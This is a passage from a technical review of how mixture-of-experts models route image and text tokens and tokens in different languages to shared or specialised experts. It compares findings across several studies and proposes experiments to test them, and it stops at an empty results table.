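The researchers also compared free routing with a design that sends all image tokens to one feed-forward network and all text tokens to another. Free routing gave clearly lower prediction error on both captions and mixed documents. The researchers suggest that a model benefits from being able to specialise in some places and share in others.

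The comparison doesn't isolate that benefit, though. The freely routed model could store more because it had eight experts per layer, while the fixed design had only one network for each modality. LIMoE provides a fairer comparison because all its versions had 32 experts, and it found that fixed pools for images and text did as well as free routing. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* also tested just one arrangement of experts and cautions that others might give different results.

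*MoEMB* includes a similar comparison with an even larger confound. Its main model scored 70.4 on a benchmark of 78 search tasks, against 64.2 for a version with one fixed expert per modality and 63.6 for an ordinary network. But the main model came from a much larger pretrained network whose experts and routers had already learned to work together, so the six-point difference can't be attributed to sharing experts across modalities.

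### Where the depth profiles agree and differ

Other studies have looked at how the separation of images and text changes with depth. *SMoES* (2026) examines a model whose training guides the router by modality, and *Seeing but Not Thinking* compares written instructions with images of the same instructions.

| Model or study | Early layers | Further on | End of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoEMB* | Separate, with a peak at layer 4 | More and more shared up to layer 38 | Separate again in the last layer |
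| *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* | Most separate in the first layer | Most shared in the middle | Separate again over the last layers |
| *Seeing but Not Thinking* | Many visual experts | Fewer in the middle | Many visual experts |
| *SMoES* | Separate | More shared with depth | No return reported |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | More alike | Difference grows | Most different |

Sharing follows the same general shape in the first two models, but it peaks at different depths. In MoEMB, it keeps increasing almost to the end, while in the natively trained model it is greatest in the middle and then declines over several layers. The models also differ in size, number of experts and training goal, and their specialisation was measured differently, so any of these might explain the difference.

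The training goal is a plausible explanation for why some models separate the modalities more than others, since the last layers have to prepare the output. A model that writes text has to turn its internal vectors back into word pieces, a step that image tokens don't need. HunyuanImage 3.0 produces both text and images, which may be why its routing separates the modalities more in deeper layers. MoEMB produces neither, so separating the modalities before the end is less useful.

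*MoEMB* attributes the separation in the last layer to the construction of the final embedding. This is doubtful for most tokens, because the model takes its embedding from one special token, and what the last layer's experts do to the other tokens doesn't affect the output. The separation may instead be left over from Qwen3.5's pretraining, when the last layer had to help predict the next word at many positions.

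*Seeing but Not Thinking* compares two versions of each instruction, which have the same content in different formats. It finds few visual experts in the middle layers, meaning that the same instruction activates similar experts there in either format. Because the content is matched, this is better evidence for a shared middle than a comparison of photographs with unrelated text would be. However, the paper also questions whether images activate the mathematics experts in these layers as well as they should.

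*SMoES* provides weaker support because it guides the router with scores for how far images and text have merged. These scores increase with depth, so the resulting profile across layers is partly built in. Without this guidance, experts handled both modalities at once, which *SMoES* describes as a limit on the model's capacity. This suggests that sharing can also mean that experts have failed to specialise.

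### Experts shared across languages

Researchers have asked a similar question about languages in text-only models. Bandarkar and colleagues found the most overlap between languages in the middle layers and call the experts there "language-universal". Languages were most clearly separate in the last layers, where text in languages other than English used a narrower set of experts and neighbouring tokens tended to use the same ones.

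The explanation resembles the one for modalities. The first layers have to process the word pieces of a particular language, and the last layers have to produce them. The middle layers can use meanings that the languages share. For example, a question about the boiling point of water uses different word pieces in Korean and Spanish, but answering it requires the same fact.

Bandarkar and colleagues also tested whether this overlap matters by making the routing of text in other languages more like that of English text. Performance in those languages improved consistently, under conditions that fitted their analysis of the layers. They conclude that similar routing probably helps a model apply what it learned in one language to another.

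This intervention is stronger evidence than routing counts. But English usually makes up most of a model's training text, so the experts used most for English may be better trained. Sending Swahili to them could help even if they were not a shared core for all languages. Steering tokens towards the experts used most for a less common language would help to separate these explanations.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind, with Spanish as one of the target languages. The table gives the range of changes across eight reported accuracy scores.

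| Layers steered towards Spanish | Largest loss | Largest gain | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −6.0 points | +2.4 points | −0.75 points |
| Middle | −1.6 points | +1.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Late | −3.6 points | +0.8 points | −0.5 points |

Steering the middle layers did the least damage, as one would expect if languages already share experts there, but it didn't improve the average. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests tests of only 250 questions, so many of the changes amount to a few answers. The results don't contradict the gains from steering towards English, but they give no reason to expect that steering towards any shared language would work as well.

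Sharing an expert across languages is also easier than sharing one across modalities. Korean and Spanish text pass through the same table of word-piece vectors, and they share digits, some punctuation and many names. Images enter through a different input layer and often show things that no nearby text mentions. An expert that serves ten languages is therefore only indirect evidence that one could serve both images and text.

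### A standing committee of experts

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looks for experts that serve every subject, and calls them a "standing committee". The test material is MMLU, the collection of exam questions, with its subjects grouped into nine domains. For every layer, the method works as follows:

1. It averages the routing weight of each expert over the questions in a domain and ranks the experts. An expert outside the top k gets the rank k + 1.
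2. It keeps the experts that reach the top k in more than 80% of domains. With nine domains, this means at least eight.
3. For each remaining expert, it calculates the average rank and how much the rank varies between domains.
4. It drops any expert that another one beats on both counts. The experts left over form the committee.

Suppose three experts pass the second step. Expert A has an average rank of 1.2 and a variation of 0.4, expert B has 2.0 and 0.1, and expert C has 3.0 and 0.6. A ranks higher than B on average, but B's rank varies less, so both stay. C drops out because A is better on both measures, even though C serves at least eight of the nine domains.

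Few experts would pass the 80% test by chance. In a layer with 64 experts and k = 8, an expert ranked at random in each domain would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the top eight in at least eight of nine domains. Experts that pass must have some property that attracts tokens from many subjects. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that general experts account for most activations in the language models they studied.

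In the depth profiles of MoEMB and the multilingual models, the shared core is a range of layers in which most inputs use similar experts. A standing committee is a different kind of shared core, made up of a few experts within a layer that also contains more specialised ones. The group in ERNIE 5.0 that is repeatedly active for text, images, video and audio resembles such a committee. A model can have both kinds of core, and the compact group that *MoEMB* describes would be a committee found mainly in deep layers.

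This also helps reconcile the competing views of specialisation. A layer could send every token to two general experts and six specialised ones. Someone counting specialised experts would then correctly find plenty, while someone counting the experts with the most tokens would correctly find mostly general ones. *The Illusion of Specialization* concentrates on the highest-ranked experts, so it is well suited to finding a core but less suited to showing that the remaining experts are not specialised.

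The test material also limits the result, because all nine domains consist of exam questions, which share a format and many common words. An expert that responds to phrases such as "which of the following" could be counted in the committee even if it encoded no subject knowledge.

### Other explanations for the overlap

The same data can support a report of widespread specialisation or of widespread sharing, depending on the threshold for counting an expert as shared. In Qwen3-VL, Marsili and colleagues found that activations were rarely balanced between the modalities in any layer. Experts formed two clusters, one with a text share of at most 5% and another around 60 to 65%, a range that alone contains 433 experts. Marsili and colleagues treat the second cluster as leaning towards text, but its experts take image tokens at more than half the rate of text tokens, so under MoEMB's threshold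 they would not count as preferring either modality. Sharing in Qwen3-VL mostly consists of images using experts that also handle text, since the image specialists take very little text.

*MoEMB* also used only 160 inputs, which can't represent everything people might search for. But random noise is unlikely to have created the convergence, because small samples tend to make two distributions look more different than they are, especially with 256 experts to compare, and the same samples showed strong separation in layer 4. The count of 43 experts that still prefer a modality may be too high, because an expert that receives only a few tokens can easily get them all from one modality by chance. The paper's plot includes an estimate of this noise.

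Uneven load is a more serious problem. If two experts receive nearly all the tokens in a layer, images and text will appear to share experts whatever those experts do. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small emotion-recognition model, which effectively used 1.88 of its seven experts on average. In the worst run, two experts received 99.1% of the test samples and three received none. In a typical run, three of the four emotions had the same main expert because routing had failed, not because that expert had a skill common to those emotions. When the researchers let information from the modalities mix before the expert layer, the effective number of experts rose to 3.25, but accuracy did not improve.

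That model routes whole samples that already combine several modalities, so it isn't evidence that image and text tokens converge through collapse. It does show why studies need to report how many experts are effectively in use alongside any measure of overlap. *MoEMB* plots this number for each layer. The compact group in the deep layers could be a useful core or a milder version of the same concentration. Adding load-balancing and stabilising penalties to the embedding training lowered the overall score from 69.5 to 66.6, which favours a useful core. However, the penalties may have done harm simply by disturbing routing learned in pretraining. Collapse is a less likely explanation in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, because that model was trained with load balancing from the start.

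Shared experts might also handle tokens that carry little information in any modality. Blank areas of a document page, plain sky, punctuation and padding may all need very little processing, so a router could send them to the same few experts. In LIMoE, some experts did receive mostly padding. Such experts would be shared across modalities without representing concepts common to images and text. Researchers could check for this by leaving out these tokens and comparing, for instance, patches that show a dog with the word "dog". In *MoEMB*, the written instruction that comes with every input also creates overlap, because even the visual inputs contain some text. But this applies equally to all layers, so it doesn't explain the change with depth.

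MoEMB's convergence might result from training it as a search model, and so be weak evidence about other multimodal models. Like LIMoE, it learns by contrastive training, which makes the vectors of matching images and texts more alike towards the output. A linear router would then tend to choose the same experts for both.

Two facts make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The main version of MoEMB kept the router's weights frozen during embedding training and scored the same as a version whose router could change. Its routing rules therefore come from Qwen3.5's pretraining, although the token vectors that reach the router did change. The natively trained model also used the same experts for different modalities in its middle layers, without any contrastive training. Running the same 160 samples through the original Qwen3.5 model would show how much of the convergence existed before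 embedding training.

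## Whether text and image routing differ in kind

Most of the evidence that language experts specialise by word and vision experts by subject comes from separate models, which also differ in size, data and training goal. Marsili and colleagues compared the two modalities inside the same models and found a similar contrast. Text token vectors grouped best by part of speech, while image patch vectors grouped best by source dataset. Related objects also tended to share experts. These results don't establish that text and image routing differ in kind, because the main comparison measures token vectors rather than routing, its labels for words and patches are not equivalent, and at least one of the models was trained on text alone before it received any images. Routers may simply sort tokens by the largest differences between their vectors, in either modality.

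### The modality split in three models

Marsili and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 3,840 image patches from seven collections, including tissue slides, flowers and illustrated mathematics problems, and 3,840 text tokens from seven sets of written questions on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and law. In Qwen3-VL, the experts' text shares had two peaks, with 462 experts at 0 to 5% and 433 at 60 to 65%, rather than clustering near 50%. Most experts stayed on the same side of 50% when the researchers changed the size of the images, so resolution doesn't explain the split.

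The peaks suggest that image experts are extreme and text experts are milder, but part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. With equal samples and the same number of experts per token, exactly half of all activations come from text. If some experts take almost nothing but images, the others must average more than half text. The data of Ge and colleagues show roughly how much more. In Qwen3-VL, the 727 vision-exclusive experts received 24.8% of the image assignments and 0.6% of the text assignments. If each of the remaining experts counts in proportion to its use, their average text share is

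(1 − 0.006) / ((1 − 0.006) + (1 − 0.248)) = 57%

Experts that favour images without being vision-exclusive further raise the average text share of the remaining experts. A text share of 60 to 65% is therefore close to what an expert with no preference would have once the patches routed to image specialists are excluded.

Few experts in Qwen3-VL take almost only text, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why. Ge and colleagues counted the experts that take almost only text and those that take almost only images, after correcting for unequal numbers of tokens.

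| Model | Routed experts | Text share of at most 5% | Text share of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6,144 | 983 | 89 |
| Kimi-VL | 1,664 | 208 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | 3,840 | 292 | 521 |

Gemma 4 has more experts specialised for text than for images, so the nature of images and text can't alone explain the asymmetry in Qwen3-VL.

The two studies disagree about Kimi-VL. Marsili and colleagues found that the distribution of its experts' text shares was close to single-peaked, with most experts neutral, and suggest that this is because it has only 64 experts per layer. Ge and colleagues placed 12.5% of its experts at or below 5% text, not far from the 16% in Qwen3-VL, and described the two models' distributions as having the same shape. Differences between the samples may be enough to explain the disagreement. The learned offsets that Kimi-VL adds to its routing scores could also explain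 it. Marsili and colleagues define routing by the highest softmax scores, with no offsets. If they applied that definition literally to Kimi-VL, they would have missed many image experts, since most of its vision-exclusive experts disappear without the offsets. But the definition may just be simplified notation.

Marsili and colleagues also compared how routing weight falls from a token's top-ranked expert to its lowest-ranked one. In all three models the fall was steeper for text tokens than for image patches, and its steepness hardly varied between medicine, mathematics and satellite or aerial images. But the average weight of the top expert never exceeded 0.5 in either modality, so the difference between text and images, though consistent, is one of degree.

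### What the nearest-neighbour test measures

The contrast between grammar and subject comes mainly from nearest-neighbour purity, the share of a token's closest vectors that have the same label. Marsili and colleagues took patches from 12 image datasets and text tokens from 12 text datasets. They labelled the patches by dataset, average colour or position, and the text tokens by dataset or part of speech. Each set of labels had 12 equally common categories. Dataset labels gave much higher purity than colour or position for patches, but part of speech gave higher purity than dataset for text. Both results held across layers in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL.

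A two-dimensional map of the vectors in one layer of Qwen3-VL suggested something similar. Patches formed tight clusters, and datasets from the same domain overlapped, while text tokens were more spread out. The router's expert vectors lay mostly near the patches on the same map.

None of this measures which experts the tokens used. The router responds to a token vector only along certain directions. Suppose vectors have three coordinates and the router uses only the first two. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) are far apart but get the same scores, so they go to the same experts. In the same way, patches from different datasets could form separate clusters and still share all their experts.

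Patches from the same image may also inflate the result. The published procedure excludes a patch from its own list of neighbours but does not specify whether other patches of the same image are excluded. Such patches often look alike and have already exchanged information through attention. They always share a dataset label, but their colour and position vary. If six of a patch's ten nearest neighbours came from the same image and the other four were spread evenly over the 12 datasets, purity by dataset would be 63%, against a chance level of 8%, even with no information about subject in the vectors.

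The test is similarly biased towards part of speech in text. Every occurrence of "the" starts from the same embedding, so its nearest neighbours are likely to be other occurrences of "the", which are all articles. A fairer test would exclude neighbours that come from the same image or passage or have the same word piece.

Even without these problems, purity by dataset is not the same as purity by domain. Each image dataset has its own resolution, colours and drawing style, and these can be visible in a patch even when the subject isn't. Four of the 12 image datasets are medical, and at least two of those contain tissue slides. If subject mattered most, patches from these sets should often be one another's neighbours, which would lower purity by dataset. High purity by dataset is therefore partly evidence that the collections look different. The text datasets also overlap in subject: three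 are on medicine and at least two contain mathematics problems. If a medical word's neighbours were spread evenly over the three medical sets, its purity would be 100% by domain but only 33% by dataset.

Marsili and colleagues addressed this by repeating the test with three domains (medicine, mathematics, and satellite or aerial images) and two datasets for each. Domain again gave the highest purity for patches. For text, part of speech was only narrowly ahead of domain, and both were above chance. The contrast between the modalities was therefore smaller with broader labels. However, neighbours from the same dataset still counted as matches, so the repeated test doesn't show whether patches resemble those from a different dataset in the same domain.

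The labels also differ in detail. Part of speech describes a single token precisely, but no label for patches is equivalent to it, and average colour is much cruder. Labels for fur, printed letters, leaves or the edge of a bone might have grouped patches better than the dataset label did. The test shows that subject is a better label for patches than colour or position, but not that subject matters more than every local property.

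### Evidence from routing counts

Marsili and colleagues' test on object classes uses routing counts, so it is more direct evidence of what experts receive. They took 100 images from each of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For each of the 19,900 pairs of classes, they calculated how far the overlap between the two classes' experts exceeded those classes' usual overlap with other classes. All the images come from one collection, so differences between datasets can't explain the result.

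They compared this overlap with the distance between the class names in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The distance is

D = 1 − 2 depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where a and b are the classes and c is the most specific category that contains both. Two classes at depth 10 are 0.2 apart if they share a category at depth 8, and 0.8 apart if the closest shared category is at depth 2. Expert overlap fell as distance grew, with a correlation of −0.380 in Qwen3-VL, −0.349 in Kimi-VL and −0.343 in Gemma 4.

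This is good evidence, from three models by different developers, that related objects share experts more than unrelated ones do. But with a correlation of −0.380, distance in WordNet accounts for only about 14% of the variation in overlap. Related objects also tend to look alike, so the overlap could reflect appearance rather than meaning. Marsili and colleagues point out that some pairs with high overlap, such as jellyfish and sea slugs or tabby cats and golden retrievers, look quite different. Yet jellyfish and sea slugs both appear under water, and cats and retrievers both have fur and are often photographed indoors. Comparing classes that look equally similar but differ in meaning would help to separate the two explanations.

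Marsili and colleagues did not run the same test on words. Running it on sentences about the same 200 objects would show whether "jellyfish" and "sea slug" also share more experts than unrelated nouns do. Without that comparison, the object test supports the view that vision experts divide by subject but doesn't show that language experts behave differently.

### ExpertLens and its controls

Marsili and colleagues also developed ExpertLens, a method for finding an expert's subject without running any data through the model. A language model's output layer holds one vector for each entry in its vocabulary and normally compares them with a token's final vector to predict the next word. ExpertLens compares them with an expert's router vector instead. If U contains the output vectors and w is the router vector, the scores are

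z = U w

The method takes the ten vocabulary entries with the highest scores and uses Qwen3-VL to identify which belong to a given domain. An expert counts as medical if at least nine of the ten are medical.

In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this gave 23 experts for medicine, 44 for mathematics and 34 for satellite and aerial images. When the researchers ran six datasets through the model, image patches from each domain mostly used the matching experts more than the others. Text tokens did too, though the match was weaker for mathematics. Experts can therefore receive text by subject as well, at least when a few are chosen for their technical vocabulary, which is evidence against a difference in kind between text and image routing.

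The labels are rough, though. Across all layers, ExpertLens classed 2,768 of the 6,144 experts (45%) as mathematical. Qwen3-VL was instructed to count digits and mathematical symbols as mathematics, so some of these experts may respond to those characters rather than to mathematics as a subject. Marsili and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL sometimes assigned word endings such as "ly" and "ness" to medicine.

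They then tested whether the labels were useful for training. They trained Qwen3-VL on mathematics, medicine and aerial or satellite images in turn, with 4,000 examples of each. At each stage, they updated the attention layers, the routers, the output layer and only those experts that ExpertLens had chosen for the current domain. The table gives accuracy at the end of each stage. LoRA is a common method that trains small additions to a frozen model.

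| What they trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Aerial and satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by ExpertLens | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random experts from the whole model | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| Random experts that ExpertLens had not chosen | About the same as ExpertLens | Lower than ExpertLens | Lower than ExpertLens |
| The whole model | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

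Training the chosen experts worked better than training the same number drawn at random from the whole model, so the advantage doesn't come just from training fewer experts. But the mathematics results don't fit a simple division by subject. About 45% of the experts in a random draw from the whole model are labelled as mathematical, compared with none in a draw from the unchosen experts. The draw with none matched ExpertLens, while the draw from the whole model scored 3.8 points lower. If mathematical experts were what mattered, the draw without them should have done worst.

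Some of this may be noise, since each result comes from three runs. The other trained parts also matter a great deal, as training the router along with the chosen experts raised accuracy on mathematics by 11.2 points, about three times the gap between ExpertLens and random choice. The results support ExpertLens more clearly in medicine, where both random sets scored lower. On aerial and satellite images, the gap between ExpertLens and the random draw from the whole model was only 0.6 points.

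Other sensible ways of choosing experts worked about as well as ExpertLens. After all three stages, mean accuracy was 56.5% with ExpertLens, 56.0% with the experts that each domain used most often, and 56.9% with a method that also used routing counts from the other domains. These experiments show that ExpertLens can find useful experts without much computation, but they provide little evidence about whether text and images follow different routing principles, because every task combined images with written questions.

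### Models that began with text

The contrast between text and image routing could reflect the order of training, since a router that learns from text first may sort words before it has to handle any image patches. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that most multimodal language models combine a separately pretrained text model with pretrained networks for images or sound.

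Qwen3-VL belongs to this group. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) lists Qwen3 as the language model that Qwen3-VL inherits as its backbone, and lists four phases of multimodal pretraining after that, with about 67 billion, 1 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the text-only Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, uses eight experts per token and has no always-on shared experts. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has the same layout, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses the text-only model as a baseline for it.

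Gemma 4 appears to be different. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the family as natively multimodal and says the pretraining data included images. This suggests that the routers learned from text and images together, although images may not have been present from the first step. Neither routing study describes the origin of Kimi-VL, but it was probably built from a text model, as most such models are.

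Related objects also share experts in Gemma 4, so a text-only start is probably not necessary for this pattern. Gemma 4 would be the best of the three models for testing the effect of a text-only start, but Marsili and colleagues report the most important measurement, nearest-neighbour purity, only for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. For Gemma 4, they show two-dimensional maps in which patches cluster more tightly than words, with no numerical comparison against part of speech.

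Patches also reach the router in a more processed form than word pieces do. Gemma-4-26B-A4B passes images through a frozen vision network with 550 million parameters, and Qwen3-VL has a pretrained vision network, SigLIP-2. Before the first language layer, a patch's representation already includes information from the rest of the image, while a word piece enters as a fixed embedding. Comparing words and patches in layer 1 therefore compares unprocessed text with highly processed images.

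Encoder-free models, which feed patches into the language model with little or no prior processing, reduce this mismatch but don't remove it. Harwath and colleagues gave two such models, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, the same image with different text and compared the resulting patch vectors. In Gemma-4 12B, the text made little difference until layer 12. In Inkling-Small, it had almost no effect before layer 10 and only a slight effect afterwards. They conclude that the early layers take over the role of a vision network. A patch and a word can therefore be at different stages of processing in the same layer.

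Training also differs between text and image patches. A model that produces only text is trained to predict the next word at many text positions, but not at patches. A patch's vector only has to help the model predict the text that follows. This difference alone could make information about word class more prominent at text positions and information about content more prominent in patches.

### Routers may follow the largest differences

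Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation that needs no special rule for either modality. Their argument starts from the fact that a router is linear. If P holds the router's weights and h_i and h_j are two token vectors, they prove that

distance between P h_i and P h_j ≤ a × (distance between h_i and h_j) + remainder

The distance on the right counts only the directions along which the vectors vary most. The factor a measures how strongly the router responds to them, and the remainder is small if those directions contain most of the variation. Tokens with similar vectors must then get similar scores and usually the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores. The researchers confirmed both findings in the middle layers of five text models.

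If text vectors differ most by word class and image patches differ most by type of image, the same kind of router would produce both patterns. This would explain the contrast that Marsili and colleagues found, even if routing works the same way for text and images.

If this explanation is right, text routing should also depend on subject once the vectors contain enough context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, by placing the word "apple" in an everyday passage and in one about programming. The experts chosen for the word in the two passages overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. They found a similar change for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. Unlike the earlier part-of-speech studies, these tests kept the words fixed while changing the subject, but one word and one sentence in one model are a small sample.

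They also compared whole passages, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Passages with more similar average vectors used more similar experts, and pairs from different collections tended to have less similar vectors. So text routing also differs between datasets. Averaging over a passage evens out the differences between nouns, verbs and prepositions, which makes the effects of subject matter easier to see.

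The source of a text can affect routing as much as its subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took written solutions to 30 competition problems from 60 language models and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as solutions to different problems by the same language model. A dataset label combines subject with source, so when routing matches the label, we can't tell which of the two influenced it.

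A model may also route text it reads differently from text it writes. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading. The experts diverged once it began to answer the question. Marsili and colleagues' text tokens came from existing datasets, so their results may not apply to generated text. Many of these datasets also contain short questions that give each word little context, whereas an image patch can have the whole image as context.

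A load-balancing penalty could in principle add to the contrast, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, under simplifying assumptions, that such a penalty discourages the router from using a direction that all tokens share. If most training tokens were image patches, the penalty might suppress what patches have in common and leave the differences between types of image to guide routing. The researchers saw no such suppression in models balanced without a penalty. Yet Kimi-VL, which is balanced by offsets instead, has a correlation between expert overlap and WordNet distance close to that of Qwen3-VL, which was trained with a penalty.

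Results from single-modality models also favour the simpler explanation. The language model EMO learned to route by subject, V-MoE's early layers routed patches by position, and the image generator DiT-MoE hardly routed by class. Models can route words by subject and patches by something else, so neither pattern is specific to one modality.

This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any result. Every linear router depends on the token vectors, so one can always say afterwards that the observed division was the dominant one. Training also shapes the vectors and the router together. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes small language models with no separate router, in which certain coordinates of the token vector serve directly as the experts' scores. Those coordinates separated the experts more clearly than randomly chosen ones did, so the structure of the vectors can be a result of routing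 as well as its cause. To be testable, the explanation has to predict the division from the vectors before anyone looks at the experts.

### A comparison that would decide

A decisive comparison would label every token by both its local type and its subject. The local type could be one of 12 parts of speech for text and one of 12 kinds of texture or object part for image patches, with the patch labels assigned without using the model under study. Both modalities should cover the same subjects and use several datasets each. For example, researchers could choose 50 animals, tools and medical conditions and collect photographs and written passages about each.

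The measurement should then use the experts each token went to. If E is a token's set of experts in one layer, L its local type and S its subject, two quantities matter:

- I(E; S | L), the information that the experts contain about the subject once the local type is known
- I(E; L | S), the information that they contain about the local type once the subject is known

The value for subject is zero if, within each local type, tokens from every subject go to the experts in the same proportions. The value for local type is zero if, within each subject, tokens of every local type go to the experts in the same proportions.

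If the local type L is the part of speech, a router that responds only to the word piece could still give a value for subject above zero, because medical and legal articles use different nouns and verbs. For text, researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with L as the word itself, using words that occur in every subject. The value is then zero if each word, such as "of", goes to the same experts in medical articles as in legal ones. Estimates should come from images, passages and datasets held back for testing, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising a particular photograph or source. When L is the part of speech, the held-back text should also contain words that were not in the classifier's training data.

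The same calculation on the token vectors would show which information was available to the router. A second control would replace the trained router with a random one that always gives the same vector the same scores. If the random router produced nearly the same division, that division would come from the vectors and not from anything the trained router had learned.

To separate the effects of modality and training history, researchers would have to train small models from scratch on the same data and change one condition at a time.

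| Condition | Versions to compare | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Order of training | Text first, or text and images together | Routers may keep a division learned from text |
| Image input | Pretrained vision network, or raw patches | Patches may arrive with subject information already prominent |
| Objective | Predict words only, or words and patches | Words and patches otherwise have different tasks |

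Comparing text and image routing at the same layer number doesn't control for depth, because the two may be at different stages of processing there. Researchers could instead measure how much routing depends on subject and on local type in every layer, then compare the full curves. If text reached the same balance between subject and local type a few layers later than images, the difference would be in the depth at which that balance appears.

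Text and image routing would differ in kind if patches were still routed more by subject, and words more by local type, in the jointly trained model with raw patches and matching objectives. The difference would also have to be larger than expected from the token vectors and the random router. If the balance instead changed with the objective or the order of training, and routing followed the token vectors in both modalities, the simpler explanation would be enough.

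Researchers could do some of this with existing models. They could repeat Marsili and colleagues' test on lists of experts, excluding neighbours from the same image, passage or dataset. Testing Inkling-Small, a mixture-of-experts model without a separate vision network, would show whether the contrast depends on having such a network. Researchers could also run the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which have the same layout, to see how much text routing changed after images were added to training and what the experts that now handle images did before.

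## Whether an expert used by both modalities does the same work for both

A routed expert can receive images and text at similar rates and still do unrelated work for each. The best test is to remove experts and see which abilities suffer, but the main experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't show that any expert has the same function in both modalities. In Qwen3-VL, experts used by both images and text matter a great deal for processing text tokens but hardly at all for image patches. In Gemma 4, they matter for both. Images and captions come to share meaning inside several models, but this doesn't require them to share experts.

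### What "shared" can mean

Calling an expert shared can amount to any of three claims:

- The expert receives tokens from both modalities.
- The expert responds to the same concept in both, such as patches that show a dog and the word "dog".
- The model needs the expert for the same ability in both, such as counting objects in a photograph and counting them in a written list.

Routing counts can show that an expert receives both modalities. *Beyond Language Modeling*, for example, sorts experts into text, vision and multimodal ones by routing preference alone, so "multimodal" there means only that the expert receives a mix of text and image input. With finer labels, counts can also reveal a concept shared across modalities. If an expert receives 8% of dog patches but 2% of other patches, and 6% of the occurrences of "dog" but 2% of other nouns, it favours dogs in both modalities. Using ExpertLens,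 Marsili and colleagues found experts that favour both medical images and medical words, which is close to the same result for a whole domain.

Even so, such an expert might do different work for each modality, such as sharpening the outline of the dog in a patch and marking the word "dog" as a singular noun. Only removing the expert can show that the model depends on it, and the same ability has to get worse in both modalities to show that the expert does the same work for both. If removing it makes the model worse at reading road signs and at French grammar, both modalities depend on the expert, but for different work.

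### Problems that models solve as text but not as images

In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues examined multimodal mixture-of-experts models that solve a problem given as text but fail the same problem given as an image. The models may fail because they never turn the image into concepts that their reasoning can use. To check this, the researchers tested for cross-modal semantic sharing, meaning that the same content has a common representation in both formats. They instead attribute the failure to the router, an explanation that assumes this sharing exists.

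They found that visual experts and domain experts, such as those for mathematics, tend to occupy different layers. Visual experts are common in the early and late layers, while domain experts matter most in the middle ones. Their "routing distraction" hypothesis is that when a problem is presented as an image, the router makes too little use of the domain experts it would select for the text version, even though those experts could handle the problem.

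To test the hypothesis, Xu and colleagues steered routing towards the domain experts, which improved performance by up to 3.17% across three models and six benchmarks. Since the experts themselves stayed the same, this is evidence that routing affects the answers. It also suggests that domain experts can help with problems presented as images.

If the researchers ran every model on every benchmark, the 3.17% gain is the largest of 18 results. If the method had no real effect and each result varied randomly by about one point, the largest of 18 would still average about 1.8 points. A consistent improvement across models and benchmarks is therefore better evidence than the largest gain. A gain of this size may also close only a small part of the gap between text and images. If a model solved 70% of problems as text and 55% as images, three more points on images would close a fifth of the gap.

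Strengthening domain experts can also help when there are no images. Hu and colleagues did this in three language models and raised accuracy on written mathematics by up to 2.2 points. If images distract the router, strengthening these experts should help more with the image version of a problem than with the text version. Equal gains would suggest that models generally underuse these experts.

The gap between formats also appears in models without routed experts. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three such models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, on five tasks that each had an image version and a text version. For example, a model might count bananas in a picture or in a list of words. The models were usually more accurate with text. Routing distraction may widen the gap in mixture-of-experts models, but it can't be the general cause.

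Nikankin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap between images and text to timing. Patch vectors gradually become more similar to the vectors of the matching text, but by then the later positions have already received information from them. They recorded the patch vectors in a later layer, inserted them at the same positions in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap. These figures may be somewhat high because they chose the layers that worked best. The same treatment helped the text versions less in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

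### Removing experts at image or text positions

When a model answers a question about an image, the same expert may process image patches, words in the question and words in the answer. Removing the expert for all three doesn't show which use mattered. Steering the whole sequence towards mathematics experts has the same problem, because any effect could come entirely from the words in the question and answer.

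Ge and colleagues separated these roles by removing experts only at image positions or only at text positions. They studied two overlapping groups of experts that serve both modalities. "Dual-use" experts are among the 16 most used for images in a layer (8 in Kimi-VL) but are not vision-exclusive. This definition is loose, since an expert with a text share of just 10% can qualify. Experts in the other group receive at least an even share of both image and text tokens, so they are better candidates for modality-general experts.

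The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The two middle columns are averages over five image question-answering tests. The last column shows the effect of removing experts at text positions on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions without images. The rows for all routed experts use zeroing, and the other rows use re-routing.

| Model | Experts removed | At image positions | At text positions | Questions without images |
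|---|---|---|---|---|
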